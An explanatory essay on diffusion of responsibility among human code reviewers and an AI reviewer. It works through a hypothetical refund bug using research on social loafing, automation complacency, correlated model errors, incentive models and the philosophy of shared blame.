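# Diffusion of responsibility when several reviewers and an AI check the same work

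## Shared checking and the terms used to study it

Diffusion of responsibility is the weakening of each person's sense that they must act, because others could act too. The term comes from psychological research on bystanders to emergencies, but it is also relevant to redundant checking, in which two or more checkers examine the same work for the same errors, as when two radiologists read one mammogram or several programmers review one change to a program. Many organisations now add an AI reviewer, an AI system that examines work and reports possible errors, alongside the human reviewers or before them. An added checker may catch errors that the others miss, but the others may also check less carefully because of it. When everyone misses an error, it can be difficult to say who should have caught it.

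### A change to payment software

In a hypothetical case, an online shop limits total refunds on an order to the amount the customer paid. A programmer uses an AI coding tool to write a change that lets support staff issue partial refunds. The new code checks each refund against the full price of the order instead of the amount left after earlier refunds, so a customer who paid €100 can get €60 back twice. The automatic tests pass because each one issues only one refund.

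Two engineers, Ines and Oskar, and an AI reviewer check the same change. Ines knows the database and reads that part closely. She skims the refund code because Oskar wrote the old version and she is sure he will check the refund rule. An hour later, Oskar opens the change and sees Ines's approval and two comments from the AI reviewer on the refund file, about a misleading variable name and a missing value that could crash the program. Both comments are correct. He concludes that the refund file has had plenty of attention and approves the change. The AI reviewer had no access to the refund rule, which is in a finance department document. The person who set up the AI reviewer expected the engineers to check business rules.

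The set-up is close to current practice. On GitHub, a site where companies store and review code, a programmer submits a change as a "pull request", and the company can require a certain number of approvals before accepting it. By default, GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot code review, only leaves comments, which do not count as approvals, according to GitHub's documentation. It takes guidance from instruction files that the company keeps with the code, so it may never receive a rule that nobody has written there. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can turn on an option to count Copilot's approval toward the required number, for all files or only for chosen ones. One engineer and Copilot could then satisfy a rule that requires two approvals.

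Gaps in checking are harder to notice when work is well presented. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a paper on AI-written pull requests, points out that it can be unclear who checked a change's assumptions even when the change is polished and passes its tests.

### Loafing, diffusion, complacency and many hands

Attributing the whole episode to "diffusion of responsibility" conflates several problems that can occur separately and probably need different remedies.

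Ines's skimming may be social loafing, which means putting less effort into a task done with others than into the same task done alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) uses this definition. If Ines would also have skimmed the refund code as the only reviewer, she is a hasty reviewer and her skimming is not social loafing, because Oskar's presence did not cause it.

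Diffusion of responsibility is a weakening of the sense of duty, which can happen even while effort stays high. Suppose Oskar read every line and did notice something odd about the comparison, but kept quiet because he thought Ines must have already considered it. He made the effort but didn't feel responsible for speaking up. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, studied this by having participants overhear an epileptic seizure. Some believed that only they could hear it, and others that one or four unseen people could hear it too. The experimenters measured how quickly each participant reported it. A code reviewer differs from a bystander because the company has asked him by name to look, so findings about bystanders may not hold for people with an assigned job.

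Then there is automation complacency, or checking a machine's work too little because it is usually right. Months of correct comments may have led Oskar to treat the AI reviewer's silence about the refund rule as a clean result. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, note that definitions of complacency vary but generally share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, monitors it less often than a proper standard requires, and performance fails as a result. (A neighbouring term, automation bias, covers the errors that people make when they rely on an imperfect decision aid, either by missing something that the aid missed or by acting on its bad advice. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats the two as overlapping.)

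Loafing and complacency can describe the same behaviour when the partner is a machine, and *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) applies the idea of social loafing to people who work with a robot. But showing that Oskar loafed requires knowing what he would have done alone, while showing that he was complacent requires knowing how much checking the machine's work needed, which depends on how often the machine is wrong and how serious its errors are.

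The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* names Dennis Thompson as one of the first to state it, for government decisions involving many officials. Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart define it more strictly, as a case in which one can reasonably hold the collective morally responsible but none of the individuals (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*). In the refund case, the problem arises only after the money is lost. Ines relied on the colleague who knew the refund code, Oskar relied on Ines and on a tool with a good record, and whoever set up the tool relied on both engineers, while the tool itself cannot be held responsible. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025), a survey of developers on the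 future of code review, observes that developers remain formally accountable even as it becomes less clear who has the authority to evaluate the code.

This last problem can arise even when nobody slacks. If three diligent checkers had never seen the finance document, the company would have the same difficulty deciding whom to hold to account.

### Who checks when, and who sees what

Checkers can work at the same time (parallel checking) or one after another (sequential checking). Two pilots who both monitor the autopilot are checking in parallel. Two nurses are checking in sequence when one calculates a patient's dose and the other then recalculates it.

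Sequential checking can be blinded or unblinded. In blinded checking, the later checker does not see what the earlier one found, as when a second radiologist reads a mammogram without the first radiologist's marks. In unblinded checking, the later checker sees the earlier findings, as when an airport screener flags a suspicious item on the X-ray image of a bag and a colleague examines that item. Even when blinded, the second radiologist knows that someone else reads the same images, so loafing is still possible in principle.

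Code review tends to become sequential and unblinded, especially when an AI reviewer takes part, even if a programmer requests all the reviews in parallel. GitHub says Copilot usually finishes in under 30 seconds, so its comments are likely to be on the page before any engineer starts to read. The exchange is also mostly one-way, because engineers see Copilot's comments but Copilot does not see their replies. If an engineer replies "this misses the refund rule", only colleagues see the correction.

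### Errors, error types and owners

The detection rate is the share of errors in a piece of work that a checker or set of checkers finds. An error that gets past every checker is called an escaped error. Outside experiments, the true detection rate is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many errors the work contained. One way around this is to plant known errors, called seeded errors, and count how many the checkers find.

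An overall rate can hide large differences between types of error. An error type here means a class of errors defined by what a checker must look at to find them. A checker can spot the missing value in the refund file from the code alone, but spotting the double refund also requires the finance rule and the idea of trying two refunds in a row. A set of checkers may find most errors of the first type and almost none of the second. When several checkers tend to miss the same type of error, they have a shared blind spot.

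In the payment case, the company's records show three reviews of one change. All three may have checked for the missing value, but none checked the refund rule, so there was no redundancy to lose on that rule. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what practitioners write about code review, distinguishes AI that assists human reviewers, AI that reviews for only some concerns, and full automation. If a company uses its AI reviewer for only some concerns and the engineers believe it covers all of them, the remaining concerns can easily go unexamined.

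An owner is the one named person who must make sure a given type of error is checked for and who answers for any that escape. This definition joins two senses of responsibility that, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, van de Poel and his co-authors keep apart: a forward-looking obligation to see that something happens, and backward-looking accountability, blame or liability for what did happen. If Ines owned refund-rule errors, she would not have to find every one herself. She could ask Oskar to check the rule, or give the AI reviewer the finance document and then test the reviewer with seeded violations. She could not simply assume that someone else was checking. An AI reviewer can carry out the check for her, but it cannot be the owner because it cannot answer for an escaped error in the way the definition requires.

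### What would count as evidence of loafing

The basic test compares a person who shares the checking with the same person, or a similar one, checking the same kind of material alone. Researchers can compare effort, such as the time spent or the portion of the work examined, or results, meaning the errors found and the false alarms raised. A fall in either under shared checking is evidence of loafing if nothing else differs between the two situations.

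Working in a group often changes more than effort. People may also get in each other's way, which lowers output. Schimmel and Daniel's *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)* describes how Ingham and colleagues separated the two effects in a 1974 rope-pulling experiment. Blindfolded participants pulled alone but believed that others were pulling with them. Because they had no partners to get out of step with, any loss of force must have come from reduced effort. Experiments on checking can use the same method by telling participants about another checker who doesn't exist.

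Individual and team performance also need to be measured separately. Suppose the company seeds a change with ten errors and Ines finds six working alone. On a comparable change that she knows Oskar will review too, she finds five. Oskar's score also drops from six to five. Assuming the drop is more than chance, both engineers have slackened. If two of the errors appear on both lists, the pair has found eight, so the second reviewer was still worth having. If they found the same five errors, the pair did worse than Ines alone. And if neither had slackened but both had found the same six, the second reviewer would have added nothing. A poor team result is therefore weak evidence about effort, and a good one does not rule out loafing. Checkers who miss errors independently can gain a good deal by working together, but independence is a strong assumption.

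Review logs are harder still to interpret. Suppose Oskar used to spend 40 minutes on a change of this size and leave eight comments, but since the AI reviewer arrived he spends 25 minutes and leaves three. He may have reasonably stopped looking for missing values and bad names, which the tool reliably finds, while still reading the refund logic as carefully as before. Or he may still check names closely but rush through the refund logic because the tool flagged nothing there. The log would look the same in both cases. He might also leave fewer comments because the code has improved, or because he sees no point in repeating what the tool has already posted.

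If loafing only means putting less effort into a shared task than one would alone, even the sensible version of Oskar is loafing. It seems better to ask what harm the reduction did and what he based it on. Reducing his effort is reasonable when he has good grounds to think that the other checker covers a given type of error, and when the errors that slip through as a result do less harm than the freed time does good. In the payment case, he had no such grounds for the refund rule.

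Research on complacency faces the same difficulty. Some researchers hold that complacency can be inferred only after an error has occurred. Merritt and colleagues call this somewhat circular, because the missed error is then both the evidence of complacency and its effect. They also report the view that shifting attention away from a highly reliable machine may be rational. The alternative is to work out how often a person should check the machine and compare that with how often they do. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does this for a flight simulation by assigning costs to the ways people divide their attention. Few workplaces have made such a calculation, so a manager who calls a reviewer complacent is usually guessing how often the reviewer should check.

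An unchanged review time does not prove unchanged attention either. Cymek and colleagues discuss "looking but not seeing", in which a person goes over all the material at the usual pace but takes in little of it. Only the detection of errors would reveal the difference. Questionnaires with items such as "I felt responsible for the task" measure the sense of responsibility directly, but they cannot settle the matter alone. People may not notice that they have eased off, and Cymek notes that research has not settled whether loafing is a conscious choice.

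### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Mathematical models show what follows if checkers miss errors in a certain pattern or weigh effort against reward in a certain way, but not whether real checkers do. Laboratory experiments can establish that sharing a task caused a change in effort or detection, because the experimenter randomly assigns people to work alone or together and knows where every error is. However, the sessions are short, and participants who feel observed may loaf less than they would at work. Field experiments also use random assignment, but in real workplaces, where the count of missed errors is usually incomplete.

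Observational data, such as hospital records or the review histories of software projects, cover far more work than any experiment, but they leave cause and effect uncertain. If code changes with four reviewers have more missed errors than those with two, that may be because managers send the riskiest changes to more people. Case reports can show in detail how one error got past every checker and what each of them believed the others were doing. They provide little evidence of how often this happens, because an error that the second checker catches seldom leads to an inquiry.

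## What probability and incentive models predict when a checker is added

A second checker helps only with the errors that the first one missed, so the arithmetic of redundant checking is easiest to do with misses. Suppose Ines finds 70% of the errors in a change and misses 30%. If Oskar also misses 30%, and his misses have nothing to do with hers, he misses 30% of what she left behind, or 9% of the total. Together they find 91%. For any number of independent checkers with detection rates p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the joint detection rate is:

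1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ), or 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ) for short.

Cymek adds a third checker to the same 70% case, which raises the rate to 97.3%. The second checker adds 21 percentage points and the third only 6.3, because there is less left to find.

The formula counts an error as caught if any one checker objects. It also leaves out false alarms, which accumulate in the same way. If each of two independent checkers wrongly flags 10% of sound changes, together they flag 19%, and someone has to deal with every flag.

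### How much slackening a pair can absorb

If both engineers ease off and their individual detection rates fall to q, their combined detection rate is 1 − (1 − q)². When q is 1 − √0.3, or about 45%, this equals the 70% that Ines would find alone. Each engineer's detection rate can therefore fall by more than a third before one reviewer working at full effort would do better. With three checkers, the break-even rate falls to about 33%.

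If checkers are independent, loafing has to be severe to make a second checker worthless, but milder loafing can still mean that the second checker adds little for the time spent. Two engineers who each find 50% of the errors find 75% together, which is five points more than one engineer who finds 70%, for up to twice the working time. Effort need not fall when people work with others. According to Cymek, it might rise, because people may compete with each other or try harder to make up for a weak partner.

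### When checkers miss the same errors

Independence can fail even if the checkers never influence each other. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and each engineer finds 95% of the easy errors and 45% of the hard ones. Each engineer still finds 70% overall. But the pair finds 99.75% of the easy errors and 69.75% of the hard ones, which averages about 85% instead of 91%. An error that Ines missed is probably hard, so Oskar is likely to miss it too.

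Engineers who estimate the risk of nuclear accidents have a standard way to allow for dependence between tasks, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Swain and Guttmann (1980) set it out in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. An analyst starts with the probability k that someone would fail at a task in isolation, then chooses one of five levels of dependence on the task before it. The level sets how far the failure probability moves from k toward certainty if the earlier task failed. The table applies the formula for each level to two checkers who would each miss 30% of errors in isolation. Its last column shows how high each checker's own miss rate could rise before the two together caught only 70% of errors, the same share as one original checker alone.

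| Dependence | Second checker's miss rate on errors the first missed | With k = 30% | Pair finds | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 30% | 91% | 45% |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 33.5% | 90% | 46% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 40% | 88% | 49% |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 65% | 80.5% | 58% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 70% | 70% |

Low or moderate dependence between the two checkers reduces the pair's performance only slightly. High dependence halves the second checker's contribution, and the pair can then tolerate much less loafing.

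Swain and Guttmann call full independence between a worker and the person who checks the work "most unusual". They advise analysts to assume more dependence when tasks are close together in time and space, and when the people are alike in status, training and responsibility. For checkers who follow one another on routine work, they recommend assuming high dependence, so that the second checker misses half of the errors that reach them, and giving no credit for a third checker. One of their reasons is that later checkers do not expect to find anything and may regard the assignment as make-work.

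In an experiment by Harris and Chaney on electronics inspection, the first inspection found 45% of the defects. The next two each found about 15% more, bringing the total to roughly 60% and then 75%, and inspections after the sixth found almost nothing. If each inspection had independently had a 45% chance of catching any given defect, the totals would have been about 70% after two inspections and 83% after three. The shortfall does not show that inspectors made less effort, because the remaining defects may have been harder to see.

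The exact values in the formulas deserve little trust. Swain and Guttmann called them interim. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, report that the values never had a documented technical basis and that analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Their own preliminary estimates of the step towards certainty, from student operators in a reactor simulator, ranged from 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on 12 to 16 trials, and the same operator performed both actions in a pair, so the estimates are weak evidence about two separate checkers. The formulas are more useful for showing how much dependence could matter than for forecasting a particular team's results.

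### Correlated errors among language models

AI reviewers from different providers may still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined this using multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random choice. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%. Models from the same company agreed more. Pairs of more accurate models also had more correlated errors, even after the researchers controlled for shared providers and designs.

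Other tests also found that AI models tend to make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a legal question incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range among human forecasters.

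None of these figures can be used directly in the joint detection formula, which requires the chance that the second model misses an error the first has missed. They mostly measure how similar two models' mistakes are. The Colombian test comes closer. At least one of its 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 failed on 1.6%, or about one in 60. If the models had been independent and each had got only half the questions right, all 15 would have failed on about one in 33,000. A few very hard questions, or mistakes in the answer key, could explain the difference, but adding more models of the same kind would not help with those questions.

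A majority vote of the 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. Majority voting is also a poor rule for error checking, because a company that wants to miss nothing would have a person review anything that even one model flags. That approach can catch errors that most of the models miss, but it also brings in every model's false alarms.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a 2025 study which found that when language models wrote software tests, their errors clustered tightly, while human errors were widely spread. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks their wrong answers as correct when it makes the same mistakes. In the refund case, the model that wrote the faulty limit and a second model that reviewed it could both have misunderstood the rule in the same way. Adding a human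 to an AI reviewer may therefore help more than adding a second AI, provided that the human still looks carefully.

### An AI reviewer that is strong on one type of error

Type A errors, like the missing value, are visible in the code alone, while type B errors, like the double refund, take outside knowledge to spot. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the AI reviewer finds 95% of type A errors and 5% of type B. Ines and Oskar each find 70% of each type before the AI is added, but only 40% afterwards because they rely on it. For simplicity, we assume that all three miss errors independently within each type.

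On type A, the three checkers miss 1.8% of errors (0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6), so detection rises from 91% to about 98%. On type B, they miss 34.2% (0.95 × 0.6 × 0.6), so detection falls from 91% to about 66%.

| Checkers | Type A found | Type B found | Escapes per 100 errors, equal numbers of A and B | Escapes per 100 errors, nine A to one B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two engineers at 70% | 91% | 91% | 9 | 9 |
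| AI and two engineers at 70% | 99.6% | 91.5% | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| AI and two engineers at 40% | 98.2% | 65.8% | 18 | 5 |

The same change in behaviour doubles the escaped errors in one company and nearly halves them in another. The total number of escaped errors stays the same when about 78% of errors are type A. In a company with nine type A errors for every type B error, the overall detection rate would rise from 91% to 95%, and the company might not notice that nearly four times as many type B errors now escape. If a type B error does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as a type A error, this company is worse off despite the higher detection rate.

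The engineers can also ease off more on type A than on type B before detection falls below its original level. On type A, they could stop looking and the AI alone would still catch 95%, compared with 91% for the original pair. On type B, the AI contributes so little that detection falls below its original level once both engineers' individual detection rates drop below about 69%. If they had eased off only on type A, type B detection would have stayed at about 91%, which is the reason for giving each type an owner.

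Replacing a reviewer with an AI is riskier than adding the AI as an extra check. Suppose the company counts the AI's approval towards the two it requires, as GitHub now permits, and Oskar no longer reviews the change. Even if Ines's detection rate stays at 70%, the combined rate for type B drops to 71.5%.

### Why anyone would check less

The fall to 40% is an assumption. Incentive models explain why effort might fall, and some predict by how much.

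In the volunteer's dilemma, a game that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985, several people would all benefit if at least one of them did a job. Whoever does it pays a cost c, everyone receives a benefit b, and b is larger than c. A person who is alone always does it. With n people who choose at the same time without communicating, the game has an equilibrium in which each stays idle with the same probability x. In it, nobody can gain by switching. Volunteering gives b − c for certain, while staying idle gives b unless all the others are idle too, so

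b − c = b(1 − xⁿ⁻¹).

This makes x equal to (c/b) raised to the power 1/(n − 1), and the chance that nobody checks is (c/b) raised to n/(n − 1). If the burden of checking (c) is one fifth of its benefit (b), that chance is about 4% for two people, 9% for three and 17% for ten, and it approaches 20% as the group grows. Each person's chance of checking falls from 80% in a pair to about 16% in a group of ten.

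The result depends on people not knowing who will act. The game also has equilibria in which one particular person always checks and the others never do, so the job always gets done. Assigning the check to one person can lead everyone to one of these equilibria. Seeing what others have done would also help, but an approval on a code change doesn't show whether the colleague who gave it checked the code.

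This result also depends on one check finding every error. If a check finds only 70% of errors, a second check catches another 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of all errors. That is just above the 20% needed to justify the effort, so both people check. If each check finds 80%, the second adds only 16% and is no longer worth the effort, so the increase in accuracy gives each person less reason to check when the other does.

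Swain and Guttmann describe an extreme case of a supervisor checking less because the worker is dependable. They estimate that a plant operator told to reopen a single valve forgets about once in a thousand times, and that the supervisor misses nine out of ten of those lapses because supervisors seldom check such a reliable operator. Both numbers are expert judgements rather than measurements.

### How a more reliable AI can lower effort

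Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, study the same temptation when the partner is a machine. An organisation wants to choose a good project. A human learns what the projects are worth with probability e, the level of effort, which becomes steadily more costly to raise. The AI learns it with probability E at no extra cost. If the AI has the final say, the human's effort matters only when the AI has learned nothing, and the human works until

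(1 − E)b = the cost of a little more effort,

where b is the human's benefit from the project they like best. If the human has the final say, the left side becomes (1 − Eβ)b, where β, at most 1, is the share of that benefit that the human gets from the organisation's favourite project. Effort falls as the AI becomes more reliable in both cases, and it is at least as high when the human decides.

Adding an AI can leave the organisation worse off. Under one of the cost functions that Athey and colleagues use, with b set to 1, a human who wants exactly what the organisation wants finds the answer every time without an AI. With an AI that succeeds half the time, the human's effort drops to one half, and at least one of them finds the answer in only 75% of cases. Performance returns to 100% only when the AI is perfect. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may sometimes prefer a less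 reliable AI than it could have.

This loss can occur only if the human would do very well alone and their effort responds strongly to the AI. Athey and colleagues prove that a more reliable AI always helps the organisation if effort responds weakly enough, or if the human's preferences differ so much from the organisation's that the human's choices are worth little to it.

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reaches a similar result with a model of hiring, which he then tested on professional recruiters. A candidate is either good or bad, and an AI gives the recruiter a signal of some precision. The recruiter can follow the signal without effort, or spend effort C, measured as a share of the value of a correct decision, to learn the truth for certain. Investigating is worthwhile only when the recruiter's estimate of the probability that the candidate is good lies between C and 1 −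 C. The recruiter makes no mistakes when the AI is useless, because they investigate everyone, or when it is perfect. At intermediate precision, the recruiter sometimes trusts a confident signal that is wrong, so joint accuracy is U-shaped in the AI's precision.

The dip in joint accuracy can be shallow. Suppose half the candidates are good, C is 0.1, and the AI alone would be right 87.5% of the time. Under Dell'Acqua's formulas, the recruiter investigates about 41% of candidates and the two together are right 98.4% of the time, which is close to the lowest point. If C is 0.3, joint accuracy can drop to about 91%. It cannot fall below 1 − C, because the recruiter investigates whenever the risk of error is greater than C. The left side of the U depends on the assumption that effort brings perfect accuracy. Dell'Acqua notes that if effort were fallible, the curve would look more like a J, with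 the best AI giving better results than no AI.

### Reviewers who accept the job and do not do it

A reviewer can also use AI to appear to have read the work. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models academic reviewers who can decline an invitation, accept and read the paper, or accept and submit an AI-written report. Accepting carries a small burden, and a convincing report earns a reward, such as the editor's good opinion. A more capable AI lets a reviewer get more of that reward without reading the paper.

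Suppose a reviewer loses 0.4 by accepting a review, and a convincing report is worth 1 to them. Reading the work loses them a further amount, which varies evenly between reviewers from 0 to 1. While an AI-written report submitted without reading is worth less than 0.4, no one gains by submitting one. The 60% of reviewers who lose less than 0.6 by reading accept, and all of them read. When the AI report is worth 0.4, everyone accepts, and the share of accepted reviews that involve reading drops immediately from 100% to 60%. When it is worth 0.7, the share is 30%.

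Average reviewer effort drops at the threshold because people who used to decline now join and fake their reviews. Hakobyan describes this as a collapse of reviewer effort, but the reviewers who were reading before still read. In a workplace that assigns reviewers and does not let them refuse, the sudden drop would disappear, and real reading would decline gradually as AI comments became more convincing. Hakobyan also assumes that reviewers ignore the risk of detection when they choose what to do, so deterrence has no effect in the model.

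### Redundancy that makes a system less safe

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to nuclear facilities can make them less secure, partly because guards may shirk and partly because an added guard may be the thief. In the second case, the joint formula predicts more risk with each added guard: if each has a 1% chance of being a traitor, and one traitor is enough, ten guards bring a risk of almost 10%. A similar problem arises in code review when any one reviewer can approve a change. If two engineers each independently catch 70% of errors, there is a 51% chance that at least one of them will miss a given error, so a programmer who can choose between them has an extra way to get it approved.

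Sagan's third reason is overcompensation, in which an organisation that feels safer takes more risks. The company with nine type A errors for every type B cut the number that escaped from 9 to 5 per 100. If it then lets programmers submit larger changes in less time, and the number of errors grows by about 80%, as many errors escape as before. Sagan identifies ways redundancy can backfire, but does not establish how often they outweigh the benefit.

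### When lower effort is efficient

Adding an AI can lead a checker to make more mistakes without leaving the checker worse off by their own judgment. In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter makes more mistakes with a mediocre AI than with none, but could always ignore the AI and investigate every candidate. A recruiter who chooses not to must value the saved effort at least as much as avoiding the added mistakes.

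*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how carefully to verify the result. If the worker and the institution place the same value on success, failure and effort, access to AI cannot make the institution worse off, but it can when their values differ. In one numerical example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution, so saving effort can benefit the worker while leaving the institution worse off. A small difference in a worker's ability to spot AI errors can also shift the best choice from careful verification to none.

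An employer could use pay to encourage careful work, but Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, argue that AI makes this more expensive. They assume that careful work always succeeds, that minimal work succeeds with probability q, and that AI reduces the cost of minimal work more than that of careful work. An employer who pays only for success must pay at least the difference between the two costs divided by 1 − q. When q is 70% and AI widens the cost difference from 1 to 2, the minimum payment rises from about 3.3 to 6.7. When q is 95%, as it might be if serious errors are rare, it rises from 20 to 40. The employer may settle for minimal work instead. Fahn and colleagues count this as a loss because they assume that careful work is worth its cost, but someone who defends lower effort would dispute that assumption.

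The defence is strong for type A errors, because an AI reviewer that finds 95% of them leaves a human check with one twentieth of its former value. For type B errors, the human check keeps 95% of its value, so engineers who knew what the AI covered and could adjust their effort for each type would have almost no reason to check for these less carefully. Explaining the fall to 40% on both types requires a further assumption. The engineers may not know which errors the AI tends to miss, or they may look for both types in a single reading, so that skimming for one means skimming for the other.

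## Who answers for a missed error when many people had a hand in it

Suppose the shop loses €200,000 before anyone notices the fault in the refund code, and its director asks who should have caught it. Ines, Oskar and Mara (the person who set up the AI reviewer) can each truthfully reply that they thought the check was someone else's job.

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) described this problem of many hands in government and rejected the two usual answers, which are to blame whoever is in charge or the whole group. He preferred to judge each official by what that person caused and could have done differently.

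Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of "many hands" to computing in 1996. According to Ethics Unwrapped's summary, she argued that it is one of four barriers to accountability, along with software bugs, blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits the four barriers for machine learning.

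### How blame can fail to reach anyone

The argument that a group can be responsible when no member is, as van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart's strict definition requires, goes roughly like this:

1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if something they did or failed to do helped cause it, and they acted neither in excusable ignorance nor under compulsion.
2. In a large group, every member may fail one of these conditions. One did not know, another had no real choice, and a third made no difference.
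3. In that case, no member deserves blame.
4. The group as a whole had the knowledge and the means to prevent the outcome, so the group deserves blame.

TU Delft's lecture *The Problem of Many Hands* gives an example in which four people play a part in a fire brigade's new clothing, including the director who hired the designer and the worker who cleans the outfits. The material becomes carcinogenic when it touches washing powder, and the cleaner dies. The lecture concludes that none of the four can be held responsible.

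Step 4 is doubtful here. If nobody could have known about the washing powder, the death was an accident and the group isn't to blame either. The strict definition fits better if different people each had part of the knowledge, for instance if the designer knew what the material reacted with and the cleaner knew what was in the powder. This was true in the refund case, where the finance department had the rule and Oskar knew the code.

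### Three people who relied on one another

Ines, Oskar and Mara would struggle to argue that they made no difference. Any one objection would have stopped the change, so the error got through only because every check missed it. At most, Ines can say that she might have missed the error even if she had looked.

Ines has a better argument if one approval is enough and the programmer can choose the reviewer, because she can say that Oskar would have approved the change if she had refused. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, calls this the excuse from alternative cause. He rejects it because Oskar could say the same about Ines, and then nobody would be responsible. In his view, an act still counts as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other act been sufficient to produce the outcome.

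Ignorance is a more promising defence, since none of the three knew that nobody had checked the refund rule. But Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. People can be negligent without foreseeing the particular mistake if they should have known that such mistakes were likely. By that standard, all three deserve some blame. Ines never asked Oskar whether he would check the rule, Oskar took two comments about other matters as a sign that the file was in order, and Mara did not tell the engineers what the tool couldn't check.

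Oskar might add that he had twenty changes to review that day and no choice but to hurry. Thompson advises against taking such claims literally, because they usually mean that someone else set the options. Oskar could still have withheld his approval or asked a question.

The facts would have to be different for nobody to be to blame. Suppose a written team rule assigned refund logic to Oskar, and Ines followed it. Mara had told Oskar that the AI reviewer now compared every change with the finance document, and she had confirmed this the week before by planting errors for it to catch. Then an update silently cut off the tool's access to the document. Each of them had good reason to rely on the others, and it is hard to say what any of them should have done differently.

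Cases this clear-cut may be rare. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that Thompson and the philosopher Philip Pettit were too quick to find shortfalls in individual responsibility. The dispute matters partly because, as *Responsibility Voids and Cooperation* explains, some writers use such shortfalls to argue for holding the organisation itself responsible. Thompson doesn't object to condemning an organisation, only to stopping there, because that treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent.

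He concedes that individual blame has a limit too. Oskar was inattentive for a few minutes, which seems far too small a fault for a loss of €200,000, and adding the other two lapses hardly changes that.

### Responsibility that several people hold in full

Thompson proposes assigning responsibility before the next failure. After a disaster, investigators separate individual mistakes from faults in the organisation's structure. The organisation then names overseers who must monitor that structure and change it, or recommend changes. If they neglect the job, it is clear whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the next disaster. Thompson notes the irony that this involves even more people, though their duties are more precisely defined. He also wants overseers to be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because they depend on colleagues for much of what they need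 to know.

In the version with the faulty update, an overseer would be responsible for noticing that the tool had lost access. The owner of an error type has the same kind of duty on a smaller scale.

Several people can have the same duty without it being divided among them. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, takes up the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's point that a person can be fully responsible for something without being solely responsible for it. If two assassins shoot the same victim at once and either bullet alone would have been fatal, each is fully responsible for the death.

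Kiener argues that people must answer for a harm if they helped to cause it and had a prior duty to guard against it, even if they were not at fault. His example is a lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck and still owes the parents an explanation. On this view, Ines, Oskar and Mara all have to answer for the lost money even when an update they could not have foreseen caused the loss. Kiener therefore sees an abundance of responsibility in such cases rather than the gap that others see.

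A blameless person who is answerable in this sense may only need to explain that they took proper care. Answerability also leaves open whether someone who contributes to a harm is less responsible than someone who causes it alone. Kiener says this depends on the theory of causation. If causing something means transferring energy to it, each contributor is less responsible, but that theory fits missed errors poorly because overlooking something transfers no energy. If a cause is something without which the harm would not have happened, a checker whose miss was necessary for the harm is as responsible as someone who caused it alone.

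*Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy* agrees that sharing responsibility need not reduce it, but reports that people tend to hold one person less responsible once they have identified another. If reviewers judge themselves the same way, three who are each told they are fully responsible may each feel only partly responsible. This is a reason to name one person, even if the philosophers are right that responsibility does not divide.

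### Duty beforehand and blame afterwards

Van de Poel and his co-authors distinguish five senses of responsibility: obligation, accountability, blame, liability, and the virtue of taking on obligations with good judgment. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they describe a separate problem of many hands for each sense.

The forward-looking problem can exist before anything goes wrong. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* describes it as a need for collective action. In the refund case, someone needed to check the rule, but nobody had that job. The company could have discovered this at any time by asking who checked refunds.

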